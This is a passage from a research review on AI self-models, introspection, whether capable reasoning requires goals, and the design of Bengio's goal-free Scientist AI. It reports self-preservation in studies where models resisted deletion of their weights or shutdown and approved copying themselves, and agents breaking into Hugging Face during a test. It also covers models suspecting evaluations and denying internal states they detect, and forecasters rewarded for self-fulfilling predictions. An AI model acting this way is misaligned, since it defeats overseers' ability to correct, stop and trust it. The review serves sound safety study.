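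The base version of Gemma lacked this mechanism. It reported an injected thought in about 40% of trials where there was one and 42% of trials where there wasn't, so its answers didn't show whether a thought had been injected. In another model, the ability to detect injected thoughts appeared only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Base models can reason, plan to some extent and give well-calibrated probabilities, so none of those abilities seems to require this form of introspection. A base model might have other information about itself that the test doesn't detect.

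Post-training can also teach a model to deny states that it can detect. After Macar and colleagues removed the pattern of activity associated with refusals, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model usually denied that a concept had been injected, even though its internal activity contained a clear signal of the injection, which weakened in the last layers. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the model reported 39.9% of injections, up from 0.3%, with little increase in false reports.

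*Anosognosia in LLMs* (Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata, October 2026), named after the patients' condition, tested whether models can detect that they have been quantized. Quantization makes a model smaller by storing its weights with less numerical precision. Going from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers cuts the values each number can take from 65,536 to 16, so strong quantization can damage performance.

Izawa and colleagues asked four models about their own numerical precision in 240 ways, and the models couldn't report it reliably, even when they could read their own output. But a simple classifier could identify the precision from the models' internal activity with nearly 100% accuracy in many layers. After being trained to report their precision, the models reached 100% accuracy on the quantization methods used in training but failed on new ones, so they had learned to recognize traces of particular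 methods rather than the general effects of quantization.

The comparison with patients has two limits. Izawa and colleagues point out that a stroke damages a monitoring system the patient once had, whereas a language model probably never developed one for numerical precision. Hidden information about paralysis also appears to slow patients' responses, whereas the model may make no use of the trace that the classifier found.

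### Recognizing a test

A model that cannot tell how precise its weights are may still recognize that it is being tested, because the prompt often contains evidence of the test. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases.

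This high rate of suspicion doesn't by itself show how well the model can tell tests from ordinary use, because that also depends on how often it suspects a test in real conversations. If that rate were also 96%, its suspicion would carry no information, like the base model's reports of injected thoughts, whereas a rate of 5% would mean it was very good at telling them apart. The model could act differently in tests in either case, but accurate recognition would also let it act differently in real use than in tests. Anthropic says that the model's suspicions make its real-world behavior harder to predict.

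This kind of situational awareness doesn't require a persistent self-model. A model with no record of its past could still recognize an artificial scenario and infer that researchers had written it. Removing stored facts about the model therefore might not prevent it from inferring its situation.

### Adding and suppressing self-models

Adding or removing a self-model is the most direct way to test whether it improves performance. Several groups have tried this with an attention schema, a simplified model of what a system is paying attention to. The idea comes from the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, who theorizes that the brain uses such a model to control its attention.

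In *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to follow a falling ball across a noisy screen and catch it with a paddle. The agent could see clearly only inside a small movable window. It also controlled a black square with no prescribed use. During training, the agent learned to move the square in ways that gave it clues about the window's position.

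The agent earned an average of 3.74 out of 4 for following the ball. With the square removed, its score fell to −0.82. Removing something an agent has always had is a harsh test, but an agent trained without the square also scored only −0.39 after a similar amount of training.

The square was most useful at intermediate levels of noise. When noise filled the whole screen outside the window, the window was obvious and the agent hardly needed the square. Self-tracking helped when the agent had to control something about itself that it couldn't easily see. The task was small and artificial, and the agent tracked only where it was attending at that moment.

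Other experiments suggest that attention schemas help mainly with social tasks. In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), Farrell and Ziman found that a schema improved agents' judgments about other agents' attention and helped two agents paint a scene together. The benefit was specific to such tasks and didn't come simply from a more complex network. In *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (2023), Liu, Bolotta and colleagues also reported preliminary gains when several agents worked together. But *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)* (2025) reports wider benefits from adding a schema to transformers, including faster learning and more resistance to misleading inputs.

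For a task that involves only the outside world, a self-model may not improve accuracy at all. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained networks to classify images or text and to predict some of their own internal activity. The training penalty was

L = w₁C + w₂S,

where C measures classification errors, S is the average squared error in the network's predictions about itself, and the two weights set the importance of each task.

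Increasing w₂, the weight on self-modeling, trained the networks more strongly to make their activity easier to predict, and they became simpler by two measures. Self-modeling didn't make them more accurate on handwritten digits, and when w₂ was too large, the smallest networks failed to learn the digits properly. A self-model can therefore make a network more efficient without being necessary for its main task, but it can also use up capacity.

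Experiments with prompts are less informative. *Self-Cognition in Large Language Models* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2024) used elaborate prompts to make two models describe an identity beyond that of a helpful assistant. One model did better on some reasoning tasks and worse on others, and the second did worse on most. The prompts may simply have made the models play a role, which they sometimes continued in answers to unrelated questions.

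Suppressing self-reflective language can even improve reasoning scores. *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tests models when they can't use the human-like phrases of reflection that often appear in their written reasoning. Telling a 1.5-billion-parameter model to avoid these phrases raised its first-attempt score from 28.0 to 33.1 on one general reasoning benchmark and from 7.7 to 9.4 on another. Results in mathematics were less consistent. The phrases apparently weren't essential to the reasoning, but the model could still have checked its work without them.

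### Removing the talk or the information

Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, wants developers to avoid giving AI the appearance of a self. In his 2025 essay *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, he argued for useful systems that show as few signs of consciousness as possible and don't claim to have feelings or to want things for themselves. In December 2026, TechSpot reported his argument that telling models during training that their welfare matters would make them very hard to control.

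*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) provides some support for his concern. Hao and Ho trained five existing models on statements about what "I" refers to. One version of each model learned that it was its weights, another that it was the process currently running, and others that they were their model family, their goal or their preferences. They removed any statement that expressed a desire or value or claimed consciousness.

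The models nevertheless became more protective of whatever they had learned to identify with. Those that identified with their weights rejected a proposal to delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than before, and those that identified with the running process rejected ending it 52 points more often. Resistance to other changes mostly fell, so the training had not simply made the models more resistant to change in general.

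Models that identified with something copyable also became more willing to copy themselves. The original models approved an unnecessary copy of their own deployment 15% of the time. Models that identified with their weights, family, goal or preferences did so between 42% and 53% of the time, and those that identified with the running process did so only 24% of the time.

The models were answering multiple-choice scenarios, and none tried to copy itself. The original models had also been through post-training and already showed some preference for themselves, since they almost never approved copying an unrelated system. Hao and Ho conclude that self-propagation can arise without a goal, but the models may instead have learned from the new statements what an existing preference applied to. The experiment therefore can't show that a predictor with no preferences would start to protect itself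 if it learned the same facts.

Hao and Ho argue that a model will form some idea of what "I" means during training even if its developers never specify one. A model trained not to talk about a self might still have one that affects its choices, and its developers would find this harder to detect.

Such suppression can be incomplete. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) told models not to mention certain concepts. The models avoided the words, but the researchers could still recover the concepts from the models' internal activity, and the concepts still influenced what the models wrote. The experiments with injected thoughts show that a model can also deny an internal state it can detect. Suleyman's proposal may reduce the risk that users mistake a program for a person, but developers can't treat a model's silence about itself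 as evidence that it has no self-model.

The case for accurate self-knowledge is that people need to know when a system is likely to fail. Macar and colleagues add that introspective models could tell people about their goals and uncertainties. Lindsey agrees that introspection could make models more transparent, but warns that it might also help them deceive. Models' reports about themselves are currently too unreliable to provide much of this benefit.

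Much of the useful information about a model could come from outside it, just as some patients learn about their paralysis from a video. Blandfort and Pawar predicted a model's behavior better from measurements of other models than from its own account. A predictor could receive its own test results as facts about a named system, such as that the system gets 62% of chemistry questions right, and use them to adjust its confidence without having learned to call the system "I". A capable predictor might still work out that the facts were about itself. To test whether the wording matters, researchers could train some models on the facts in the first person and others on the same facts in the third, then compare how strongly the models resist being changed.

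## Whether reasoning itself needs goals

A system could lack a self-model and still need goals to think well. Hard problems rarely come with instructions about what to try next. A mathematician has to pick a smaller result to prove on the way to the main one, and a biologist has to pick an experiment. If choosing well requires wanting the answer, removing a reasoner's goals would also remove its ability to solve hard problems.

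The argument that reasoning needs goals starts from the number of possible lines of thought. If a proof takes 20 steps, with ten plausible choices at each, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences, and a computer checking a billion per second would need more than 3,000 years to try them all. A reasoner has to ignore nearly all of them, so it needs some measure of which thoughts bring it closer to a proof. It has to learn much of this measure, because new problems raise ideas that no programmer scored in advance. If it keeps choosing well through a long task despite setbacks, it will behave as if it wants the result.

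### What a thought is worth

Around 1990, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald formalized the measure of progress as the value of computation. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines this as how much a computation is expected to improve the eventual decision, minus a penalty for the computing used. When no further computation has a positive value, the reasoner should stop thinking and act. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea to 1968, when Matheson and the mathematician I. J. Good proposed it independently. Good wanted to use it to control search in chess.

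Suppose a mathematician has time to pursue only one of two lines of proof. Line A has a 50% chance of working and line B has a 40% chance. If a proof is worth 100 points, line A is worth 50 points on average and is the better choice. Line B depends on a lemma that has a 50% chance of being true. Line B has an 80% chance of working if the lemma is true and no chance if it is false. The effort of checking the lemma subtracts 5 points.

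After the check, the mathematician would switch to line B half the time and stay with line A the other half. The average result would be

0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 50 = 65 points.

That is 15 points better than choosing line A immediately, so the check has a value of 15 − 5 = 10 points.

Now suppose another check, with the same 5-point penalty, would change the estimate for line A to either 55% or 45%. Line A would beat line B either way, so the check couldn't change the decision and its value would be −5 points. The value of a check also depends on the alternatives. If line A had a 90% chance of working, checking line B's lemma would be pointless, because line B would still be less likely to work even if the lemma were true.

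The 100 points represent the mathematician's goal. If a proof were worth only 20, checking the lemma would gain 3 points and lose 5, so the mathematician should skip it, even though none of the probabilities has changed. This is the best part of the case against separation, because it shows that beliefs alone don't determine what to think about next.

The same theory limits how much thinking a goal can justify. Hay and colleagues proved that the best policy's average number of computations can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each computation. If the two lines succeed or fail independently, someone who knew in advance which would work could get a proof 70% of the time instead of 50%. Perfect information is then worth 20 points, which justifies at most four computations on average. If the proof were worth a million points, the limit would be 40,000. So a reasoner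 with a modest stake in each answer has a reason to stop early.

### From useful thoughts to wants

In *My AGI Threat Model* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes how a system could learn which thoughts are useful. One part models the world and another makes plans. A third, the value function, learns from rewards to score the ideas in the world model, including abstract ones such as "differentiate both sides of the equation". Scores can also pass from a problem to its parts. If inventing a better microscope has a high value and the system finds that a smaller laser would make one possible, inventing the laser has to gain a high value too.

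Byrnes expects these values to keep changing while the system is in use, since it will meet ideas that its training didn't include. They may also fail to match the rewards, as when a system penalized for lying learns to avoid getting caught. He doubts that the human brain has a built-in distinction between valuing something as a means and valuing it as an end, so a value learned for one problem could outlast that problem. Directed thought could plausibly lead to persistent goals in this way, but Byrnes is describing a system designed to be goal-directed, so his account doesn't show that this must happen in every good reasoner.

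In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes a broader claim. He expects wanting and the ability to complete long tasks to increase together, and calls the connection almost tautological. By his definition, a system wants an outcome if it brings it about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever is happening inside it. It would start to seem reasonable to say that a blender wants to blend apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself in. Soares links wanting to long tasks because a large engineering project is full of surprises, and a system that drifted toward a new target after each one would rarely finish.

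He adds, with less argument, that a system may not want the outcome its training rewarded. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people want good meals and admiring friends, and they invented birth control. A system with the wrong goal that is good at getting around obstacles would treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

The link between wanting and long tasks is hard to dispute for a system that carries out a project by itself, but much weaker for one that only gives advice. For example, an engineer might ask an AI every morning how to get past the latest obstacle to building a bridge. The engineer and the AI keep returning to the goal of building the bridge, so the pair fits Soares's definition. To find out whether the AI alone fits it, the engineer could ask how to cancel the project. If the advice is just as good, the AI wasn't steering toward a bridge.

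A later reviewer of Soares's essay also mentions keeping people in the loop as a way to avoid the problem, and suggests two others for systems that act by themselves. Such a system might want to act with integrity more than it wants to finish the task, or developers might design its goals so that turning against people never looks attractive.

### Goals that end with the question

The goal that directs a search could be confined to the current question, like the destination someone gives a route-finding program.

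Byrnes suggests a more exact definition of "confined" in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021). Some effects of a computing step stay inside the algorithm and would be the same if the program ran under encryption in a sealed bunker. Other effects pass through the outside world, as when an answer changes what a user does. Processing is confined if no step becomes more likely because of its expected effects outside. A confined program might try a lemma because it could shorten the proof, but it would not word its answer to persuade a user to buy more computers.

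Russell and Wefald's theory fits the confined case well. *Learning to select computations* describes a version in which computations have no external effects and only incur a penalty. The final decision does affect the world, but it can be just a choice of which answer to give. If the answer's value depends only on whether it is true, the calculation doesn't favor one state of the world over another.

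A time limit on the goal gives less protection than this. Answering a question about how to cure a disease might take a year, which is long enough for self-preservation to be useful. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists other dangers. A question-answering system might manipulate users into asking easier questions, or change the world to make it easier to predict. A bounded task doesn't prevent this kind of behavior if the system has other ways to act. For example, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a test.

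Safety therefore depends mainly on what the system can do to reach its answer. The same is true when developers reward correct answers in training. Experiments are harder to confine than lemmas because they help only through what happens outside the computer. A system could estimate how informative each experiment would be and leave the choice to people. Its developers would then have to make sure that it didn't also favor answers that persuade people to run the informative experiments.

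### Search by a fixed rule

Search can also follow a fixed procedure. Classical game-playing programs explore moves in a set order to a limited depth and skip branches that can't affect the choice. Hay and colleagues point out that this is often wasteful, since a program can make better decisions with the same computation by concentrating on the lines most likely to help it choose.

But there may be no quick way to find the best use of that effort. Conitzer and Sandholm (2003), in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, proved that choosing what to deliberate about is computationally hard in three settings that most real systems would have to handle. This limits fixed rules and goal-driven systems equally. Both have to approximate, because wanting an answer doesn't make the calculation easier.

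One simple approximation is to value each computation as if it were the last. Hay and colleagues found that this tends to make a program stop too early. Suppose line B depends on two lemmas, and confirming either one alone would still leave line A ahead. The program would assign no value to either check and do neither, even if confirming both would make line B the better choice. Hay and colleagues developed better rules, which outperformed a standard method at guiding search in Go.

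These rules still contain a measure of progress, so they don't refute the argument from the value of computation, but they show that the measure can be separate from the part of the system that holds the knowledge. A predictor could estimate the chance that a lemma will lead to a proof within 100 steps, and a short program could choose the lemma with the highest estimate. As with the chess network that rated moves, the preference would come from the rule for choosing, which people can read and change.

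A program that always picks the highest estimate will tend to pick lemmas that the predictor overrates. More search can make this worse, because it gives the program more errors to choose from. The predictor therefore has to be well calibrated on unusual ideas, where it has the least evidence to learn from.

### Learning from finished searches

A predictor might also learn what a search would find without searching, as the chess network did. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that human text and code record solutions and corrections that a system would need a lot of resources to discover by itself. A model that learns to predict this text and code can acquire some of those solutions and corrections.

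The paper also contrasts language models, which learn to predict before they learn to act, with brains, in which prediction evolved to improve control of action. This difference weakens Soares's appeal to human evolution. Humans may have developed wants and reasoning together because evolution could only select animals that acted, but developers can train a network that never acts.

Imitation has limits, however. Published proofs leave out most of the dead ends, so a model may learn more about what a finished proof looks like than about how to recover from a bad start. Errors also accumulate. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it will complete a 100-step chain only 37% of the time and a 500-step chain less than 1% of the time. A proof checker can catch mistakes in mathematics, but long projects in the outside world rarely have anything as reliable.

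Byrnes came to believe that prediction alone probably can't produce general human-level AI, though he acknowledges that others disagree, and the experiments on base models don't settle the dispute. Yet his own design includes a world model trained only to predict, inside a larger system that plans. He is optimistic that developers could stop the predictive part from doing anything dangerous, even though he expects the whole system to be dangerous by default. So he doubts that a predictor could get far enough by itself, but he accepts that prediction and choice can be separate components.

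### What the theorems prove

Two formal results can seem to show that intelligence and agency are inseparable. The older is the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970. People often summarize it as the claim that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) explains that Conant and Ashby's theorem proves only that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must always respond to the same state with the same action. Conant and Ashby count this fixed set of responses as a model, even though the response could be identical in every state. For example, if a lamp stays lit while a button is held down, a brick on the button controls the lamp perfectly, but no one would say that the brick has a model of the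 lamp.

Richens and colleagues proved a stronger result. They considered agents that can pursue many different goals in an environment with a finite number of states, all of them visible. Each goal may require up to n subgoals in order. The agent's failure rate, δ, measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent, so with a δ of 0.2 it succeeds at least 80% as often. Let P be the true probability that a certain action leads from one state to another. Anyone who can observe the agent's choices can then estimate P with an error of at most

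√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

When P is 0.5 and δ is 0.2, the error is at most about 8 percentage points for an n of 101 and about 0.8 points for an n of 10,001. An agent that can handle long sequences of subgoals must therefore contain accurate information about how its environment works, even if it often fails.

The proof works by offering the agent a choice of goals. Suppose an action opens a door 70% of the time. The agent can aim for the door to open at most r times in 100 attempts, or more than r times. A good agent aims for more than r when r is small and switches to at most r when r reaches about 70, which reveals the probability. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see the whole state of their environment.

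According to this theorem, a sufficiently capable and general agent must have a world model. It doesn't follow that anything with a world model must be an agent, just as knowing anatomy doesn't make someone a surgeon, even though every surgeon knows it. Richens and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and they mention passive systems that are essentially world models as one approach to safety.

Their experiment provides a small example of a model without agency. They trained agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions, then used the agents' choices to recover the probabilities. The resulting table predicts what each action will do but doesn't rank the outcomes. The agents had also learned from records of random actions, so collecting the data didn't require a goal. Random actions would be a very poor way to explore anything as large as the real world, though, and the theorem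 doesn't cover how a system without goals could find the data it needs.

A second theorem in the same paper shows that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action can be optimal even if its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. Simple agency can therefore exist without a world model, but neither theorem shows that a model needs goals.

### The mathematical results of 2026

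Recent advances in mathematics are the best practical evidence for the case against separation. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, equivalent to one agent working continuously for about a century. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge guided the approach but said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

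These results came from models trained on outcomes or run as teams of agents. They show that such systems can choose productive lines of thought on problems where the right one was unknown. According to the argument from directed thought, a reasoner must do this. No system trained only to predict has produced comparable results.

But no one has tested such a system under comparable conditions. The successful models also had enormous computing power, broad knowledge from predicting text and, often, software to check their proofs. To isolate the effect of training on outcomes, researchers would have to give a base model the same computing power and proof checker, with a fixed rule to direct its search. If it still fell far behind, the case against separation would be much stronger.

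The results are also weak evidence on whether the goals have to persist. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, October 2026) describes an unreleased model that received about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each, and solved or made progress on 372. Each prompt supplied its own goal, and proving one theorem doesn't require a preference about the next. Training on outcomes may have given the model more lasting preferences, but a correct proof can't show whether it has them.

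## How the Scientist AI is meant to predict without wanting

The Scientist AI is the leading plan for a capable reasoner that has no goals. In every version, one part of the system proposes hypotheses, another estimates how likely statements are to be true, and ordinary software decides whether to release an answer. Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues have revised the plan twice since February 2025, renaming the parts and changing how the system handles forecasts that influence the events they describe.

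| | Bengio and colleagues, February 2025 | Fornasiere and colleagues, March 2026 | Bengio and colleagues, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part that proposes hypotheses | World model | Generator | Explainer |
| Part that estimates probabilities | Inference machine | Estimator | Predictor |
| What a forecast assumes about its own effects | The answer has no effect | The system gives a particular answer | The software releases a particular answer |

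In the 2025 design, the world model and the inference machine would learn separately. The world model would find theories that explain the data, and the inference machine would train on artificial examples generated from those theories. Bengio and colleagues compared this to Go, whose rules fit on a page although playing well takes a large network. In the 2026 versions, the Predictor holds most of the knowledge, and the generator extracts pieces of it as explicit statements.

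### From "X" to "someone said X"

A network that learns to continue human text picks up people's falsehoods and their habits of pursuing goals. The Scientist AI is meant to address this through contextualization, which rewrites each piece of text as a record that a certain source said it at a certain time. For example, the false claim that the Sun revolves around the Earth becomes a true statement that Ptolemy wrote that it does. Bengio (2025) called this step a "truthification pipeline" in a November talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*.

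In the rewritten data, direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven statements appear as plain facts. Everything else appears as a communication act, with its source, place and date. For example, "Hello!" has no truth value, so it becomes "Yoshua said 'Hello!'", which can be true or false. The truth of a claim that someone made becomes a latent variable, which the system never observes and has to infer from its effects. If the internet filled up with pages saying that the Earth is flat, a Predictor trained this way should learn more about the people who write such pages but almost nothing new about the Earth.

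Contextualization also changes what the system learns from text about goals. A base model trained on a character's plea not to be switched off learns to continue the plea. The Predictor would have to explain why someone wrote it. A user could then use the form reserved for facts to ask whether a claim is true, or ask separately whether a certain person would say it.

So far Bengio and colleagues have specified what contextualization must achieve but have not given an algorithm for it. The boundary between the two kinds of record is also unclear. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement, although it is a conclusion from many studies, not a measurement. Someone has to decide which conclusions are secure enough to count as facts, and the Predictor would then treat them as certain.

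The Predictor would also rarely see the factual form used for politics or history, because nearly all text outside mathematics and science consists of communication acts. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the generator to include "X is true" among the possible explanations whenever someone has claimed X, which gives the Predictor practice at judging such claims. They assume that facts will usually be the best explanations, because a single fact, such as a compound's toxicity, can explain warnings by many authors in many languages. This assumption, which the researchers say needs testing, is plausible for toxic compounds but less so where many sources repeat the same mistake or have the same reason to mislead.

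### One statement from start to finish

The Predictor's training target is a Bayesian posterior, the probability that a statement deserves once all the evidence is in. For a statement y in a context x, the target is

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

where P₀ stands for the probabilities before any evidence and Dₙ for the n records in the training data. P₀ favors simple theories. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its starting probability, so ten extra bits make it about 1,000 times less likely.

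Suppose a user asks how likely it is that a herbal extract lowers blood pressure. In the training text, the manufacturer and a university team that ran a trial both claim that it does. Contextualization turns these claims into records of what each source said.

Say the claim has a 20% chance of being true before either record, which is odds of 1 to 4. The manufacturer would probably praise its product in any case, with a probability of 95% if the extract works and 90% if it doesn't. Its record multiplies the odds by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. The university team would report success 80% of the time if the extract works and 10% of the time if it doesn't, so its record multiplies the odds by 8. The odds are now

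0.25 × 1.06 × 8 ≈ 2.1 to 1,

which is a probability of 68%. A hundred websites that copied the manufacturer's text would barely change this, because they would have copied it whether or not it was true.

No computer can do this calculation over every possible theory, so a neural network has to approximate it. Its immediate answer might be 80%. To improve on that, the generator proposes a statement that bears on the question, for example that the trial was properly blinded. The Predictor gives this a 75% chance of being true. It also estimates that the extract has an 80% chance of working if the trial was properly blinded and a 32% chance if it wasn't. The average is

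0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.32 = 0.68.

In practice the system would average over several sets of proposed statements, and it could show them to the user as an explanation.

The scaffold then checks whether releasing the answer could cause harm. Its developers have to specify the harm in advance, which here might be a patient giving up a prescribed medicine and becoming seriously ill. The scaffold queries the Predictor for the probability of this event with the answer released and with it withheld, and compares the two using log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). If the probabilities are 1.2% and 1.0%, releasing the answer raises the log-odds by about 0.18. If the limit were 0.5, the user would see the answer.

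In LawZero's example of an answer the scaffold would withhold, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives this a 55% chance and estimates a 30% chance that releasing the figure would lead to harm. If the chance of harm were only 1% without the release, the log-odds would rise by about 3.7, and the scaffold would return a symbol meaning "no prediction". Using log-odds also makes the check sensitive to rare disasters. An increase from one in a million to one in 10,000 is tiny in percentage points but raises the log-odds by 4.6.

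The check assumes that saying nothing is the safe choice. In an emergency it might not be, and Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis.

### Where the choosing happens

Training the Predictor to match a posterior leaves it little choice over its outputs. Its training penalty reaches zero only when every answer matches the posterior, and at that point each query has exactly one correct output. The Predictor also has no reason to seek out answers. If two theories fit the evidence equally well and one gives a drug a 90% chance of working while the other gives it 10%, the correct answer is 50%. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that the system would give that answer without any drive to run an experiment.

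The Scientist AI still needs a way to choose what to consider next, and the generator makes many of those choices. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed training the generator to find short explanations that reduce uncertainty about the current question. The 2026 version applies a similar rule to any learned component that chooses searches or software tools. The component's success should be measured by a closer match to the posterior, not by its effect on the world. Directed thought needs a measure of progress, and this design still has one, but it measures only the accuracy of an answer.

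Fornasiere and colleagues don't require the generator to be trustworthy. It may even produce misleading or self-serving arguments, as long as the estimator judges them neutrally. Probability theory gives some support for this. For any statement z,

P(y) = P(z) × P(y | z) + P(not z) × P(y | not z).

A perfectly consistent Predictor would therefore arrive at 68% for the herbal extract whether the generator raised the blinding of the trial, the age of the patients or an irrelevant topic. The generator could influence the answer only through inconsistencies in the Predictor's estimates. A real network will have some, and a generator could push the Predictor's answers in one direction by repeatedly raising topics on which it errs in that direction. Training penalizes these inconsistencies, but only tests on a working system could show how many remain.

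### Forecasts that make themselves true

An accurate predictor can still steer events if people act on its predictions. LawZero gives the example of a Brazilian footballer asked to forecast his own World Cup match. He can make sure he is right by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly.

The same problem can arise without any bad intent. A bank with nervous customers might have a 25% chance of failing if no forecast is published. A published forecast below 20% would reassure the customers and cut the chance to 5%, while a forecast of 20% or higher would start a run and raise it to 98%. Forecasts of 5% and 98% would therefore each be perfectly calibrated if published.

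Suppose developers trained the predictor on what happened after each forecast, using the Brier score. A calibrated forecast of p has an average penalty of p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 for the 5% forecast and 0.0196 for the 98% forecast. Training would favor the 98% forecast, which destroys the bank, because a ruined bank is easier to predict than a shaky one. The network could start with no goal of causing bank failures and still be rewarded for making its forecasts come true.

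The proposed remedy is consequence invariance, the rule that no training signal may depend on what a prediction causes. The Predictor learns from a fixed set of records. Neither its updates nor the developers' choice between saved versions may depend on what happened after someone saw its answers. Developers can add later events to the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary records to explain. The rule is demanding for a business, which would break it by replacing one Predictor with another because customers disliked its forecasts.

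The Predictor can still learn under consequence invariance that forecasts have effects, and it would make serious mistakes if it didn't. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested asking about an imagined world in which the AI's answer has no influence, for example because someone deletes the answer immediately. For the bank, the correct answer to that question is 25%, but publishing that figure would start the run.

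The March 2026 version uses a different counterfactual question. Fornasiere and colleagues propose asking the Predictor for the probability of an event "if you were to output q", and repeating the question for different values of q. In the bank example, the correct answers are 5% when q is 5%, and 98% when q is 25% or 98%. Because the question fixes the output, the Predictor gains nothing by favoring one output over another.

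Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating these counterfactuals accurately is an open problem. It is hard partly because only one forecast is released each time, so no one learns what the others would have done. In the later version, Bengio and colleagues treat each released forecast as an intervention, an action that can change later events but is not evidence about earlier ones. When a respected analyst says that a bank will fail, listeners may reasonably suspect that the analyst has seen something in its accounts. But if an experimenter sets the forecast probability of failure to 98%, that number is not evidence about the accounts, though releasing it can still start a run on the bank.

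They suggest teaching the Predictor this distinction by setting up simple situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. They also assume that any cause at work in the future was already at work in the past. That is reasonable for physics, but there is little evidence about how people would respond to a forecaster far more accurate than any human.

Something still has to choose between 5% and 98%. In March, Fornasiere and colleagues suggested a rule that ignores consequences, such as picking the forecast that commits least about the future. If that means the forecast nearest to 50%, the rule would pick 5% here. But if a run gave the bank a 90% chance of failing instead of 98%, the same rule would pick 90%, and the bank would probably fail. The later version lets the scaffold choose the forecast with less predicted harm. The system as a whole then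 steers the outcome, but it uses a rule written in code that people can audit. When no forecast is self-consistent, as when drivers avoid any road that a forecast says will be crowded, the scaffold can release the one that comes closest.

### What the formal rule allows

Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically. Their definition involves swapping possible futures that looked equally likely at the start. A consequence-invariant training process must treat a Predictor and its swapped version alike, so it can't favor a Predictor for leading to one of these futures instead of the other.

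Their example is a number that starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step. If a predictor forecasts a chance between 25% and 75% that the number will go up, that becomes the actual chance. The predictor could guide the number to 10 by forecasting 75% whenever it was lower than 10 and 25% whenever it was higher. Every forecast would be calibrated, so accuracy alone doesn't prevent a predictor from steering what it predicts.

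The rule does prevent it in this case. Up and down looked equally likely at the start, so a consequence-invariant predictor must pull toward −10 when the number is negative as strongly as it pulls toward 10 when the number is positive. But the predictor could still hold the number near 0, because swapping up and down leaves that target unchanged. The protection therefore depends on how many equally likely alternatives a dangerous outcome has. The protection is also hard to verify from a system's answers, and the researchers have not worked out exactly how the mathematical definition relates to the practical rule about training signals.

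### The safety result

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety". An honest Predictor, in this sense, gives its best estimate of the posterior, which may be wrong, without regard to the estimate's effects. The Predictor starts as a random network, too disorganized to pursue anything, and ideally ends as an honest one. The remaining worry is that training might produce something dangerous in between.

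The 2026 safety result gives a limit on that chance. It calls a Predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, even with the harm check in place, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than an acceptable amount. At any point in training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

If all possible Predictors are grouped by similar training penalties, R is the largest fraction of any group that would be dangerous if the networks were random. C is the most that training can multiply the dangerous fraction within any group. The chance of a dangerous Predictor is therefore at most R times C. If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, that limit is one in a billion. If C is a trillion, the limit is 100%, which provides no reassurance.

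Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is simple algebra once one accepts a limit on C. Its value for safety depends on the reasons for thinking both numbers are small.

They expect R to be small because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. They imagine a Predictor that checks the messages of a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 healthy users might require it to approve 100 harmful messages to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of Predictors would make any given error and the errors were independent, only one Predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all. In his 2025 talk, Bengio similarly argued that agentic predictors make up an exponentially small share of all possible predictors.

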